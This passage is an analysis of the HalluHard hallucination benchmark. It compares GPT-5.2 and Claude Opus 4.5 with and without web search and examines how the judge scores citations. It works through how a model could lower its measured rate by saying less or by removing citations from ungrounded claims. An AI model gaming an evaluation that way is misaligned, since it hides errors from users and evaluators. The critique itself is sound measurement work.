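| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search made a large difference in research and medicine but not consistently in law or coding. GPT-5.2's two-point rise in law is too small to interpret. A person reviewed 100 of the judge's legal verdicts and disagreed with 14% of the verdicts on whether the source supported the claim.

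### Missing sources and unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself failed. Subtracting this from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose reference is valid but doesn't support them.

| Model | Web search | Reference fails | Valid reference, claim unsupported (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 28.1% | 47.2% |
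| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 22.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 rarely cited a source that the judge couldn't match, but nearly half of its claims still cited a real source that didn't support them. The remaining errors were therefore harder to catch. Checking whether each source exists would have exposed 37% of the hallucinations GPT-5.2 produced without search, but only 12% of those it produced with search.

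Opus improved on both counts, perhaps partly because of the sources it cited. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so GPT may often have described papers without having their full text. Claims based on an encyclopedia may be easier to support but less useful to a researcher, and the rate doesn't measure usefulness.

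The judge can reject a reference even when the source is real. It is instructed to reject a legal citation if any detail is wrong, including the year or page number, and it once rejected a real research article because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. A claim that the source supports only in part also counts as a hallucination. Both rules favour a model that makes less specific claims and omits page numbers from its citations.

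### Whether a model could improve by asserting less

HalluHard doesn't penalize abstention. For the legal questions, the extractor is instructed to skip hedges and expressions of uncertainty, and the judge is instructed never to count an abstention as a hallucination. A model that responds that it can't verify a case therefore avoids an error, but the score doesn't reflect the user's lack of an answer. This fits the benchmark's stated focus on hallucination rather than other aspects of the response (*HalluHard* website, Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026).

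Fan and colleagues recognize that precision can rise when a model makes fewer, less informative claims, and they argue that checking a fixed number of claims per answer mitigates this. Fixing the number stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model can still improve its score by saying less. Suppose an answer has 12 cited claims, 6 of them ungrounded, and the judge checks five at random. On average, 50% of the checked claims will be ungrounded. If the model drops five of the ungrounded claims and two of the grounded ones, the judge still checks five claims, but only one is ungrounded, and the rate falls to 20%. Twelve claims is realistic, since the extractor found 128 in ten answers to research questions.

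A model could also lower its rate without saying any less. The legal extractor takes only claims with a citation, so it does not count invented statements without one. If the model in the example kept all 12 claims but removed the citations from five ungrounded ones, its rate would fall from 50% to 1 in 7, or 14%, though the reader would still receive six ungrounded claims. The formula has no penalty for breaking the instruction to cite. In the Stanford study, the response would still count as hallucinated if any of those statements were false, and as incomplete if they were true but uncited.

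The results across reasoning levels give some evidence that GPT-5.2 did not reduce fabrication simply by making fewer claims. On the legal questions, its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, while the number of claims available for checking rose from 1,267 to 1,477, out of a possible 1,500. Among these, grounded claims rose from about 680 to 1,100 and ungrounded ones fell from about 590 to 380. The number of different sources cited also rose, from 647 to 920. GPT-5.2 was evidently not leaving more answers with fewer than five cited claims, and Fan and colleagues observe that stronger reasoning tends to produce longer, more detailed responses. Because the sample was capped at five claims per answer, it does not show how many claims the longer answers contained in total.

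In coding, a narrower task seems to account for some of the improvement within a conversation. The hallucination rate tended to fall in later answers, whereas it tended to rise in the other three subjects. Fan and colleagues explain that coding conversations begin with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to write wrong code. The rate could therefore fall between the first answer and the third even if the model became no more reliable.

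Fan and colleagues examined abstention directly only in a separate test of 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without, especially on the obscure real items. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the model more aware of what it doesn't know. They didn't ask it to guess on the questions it declined, so some of those abstentions may have withheld correct answers.
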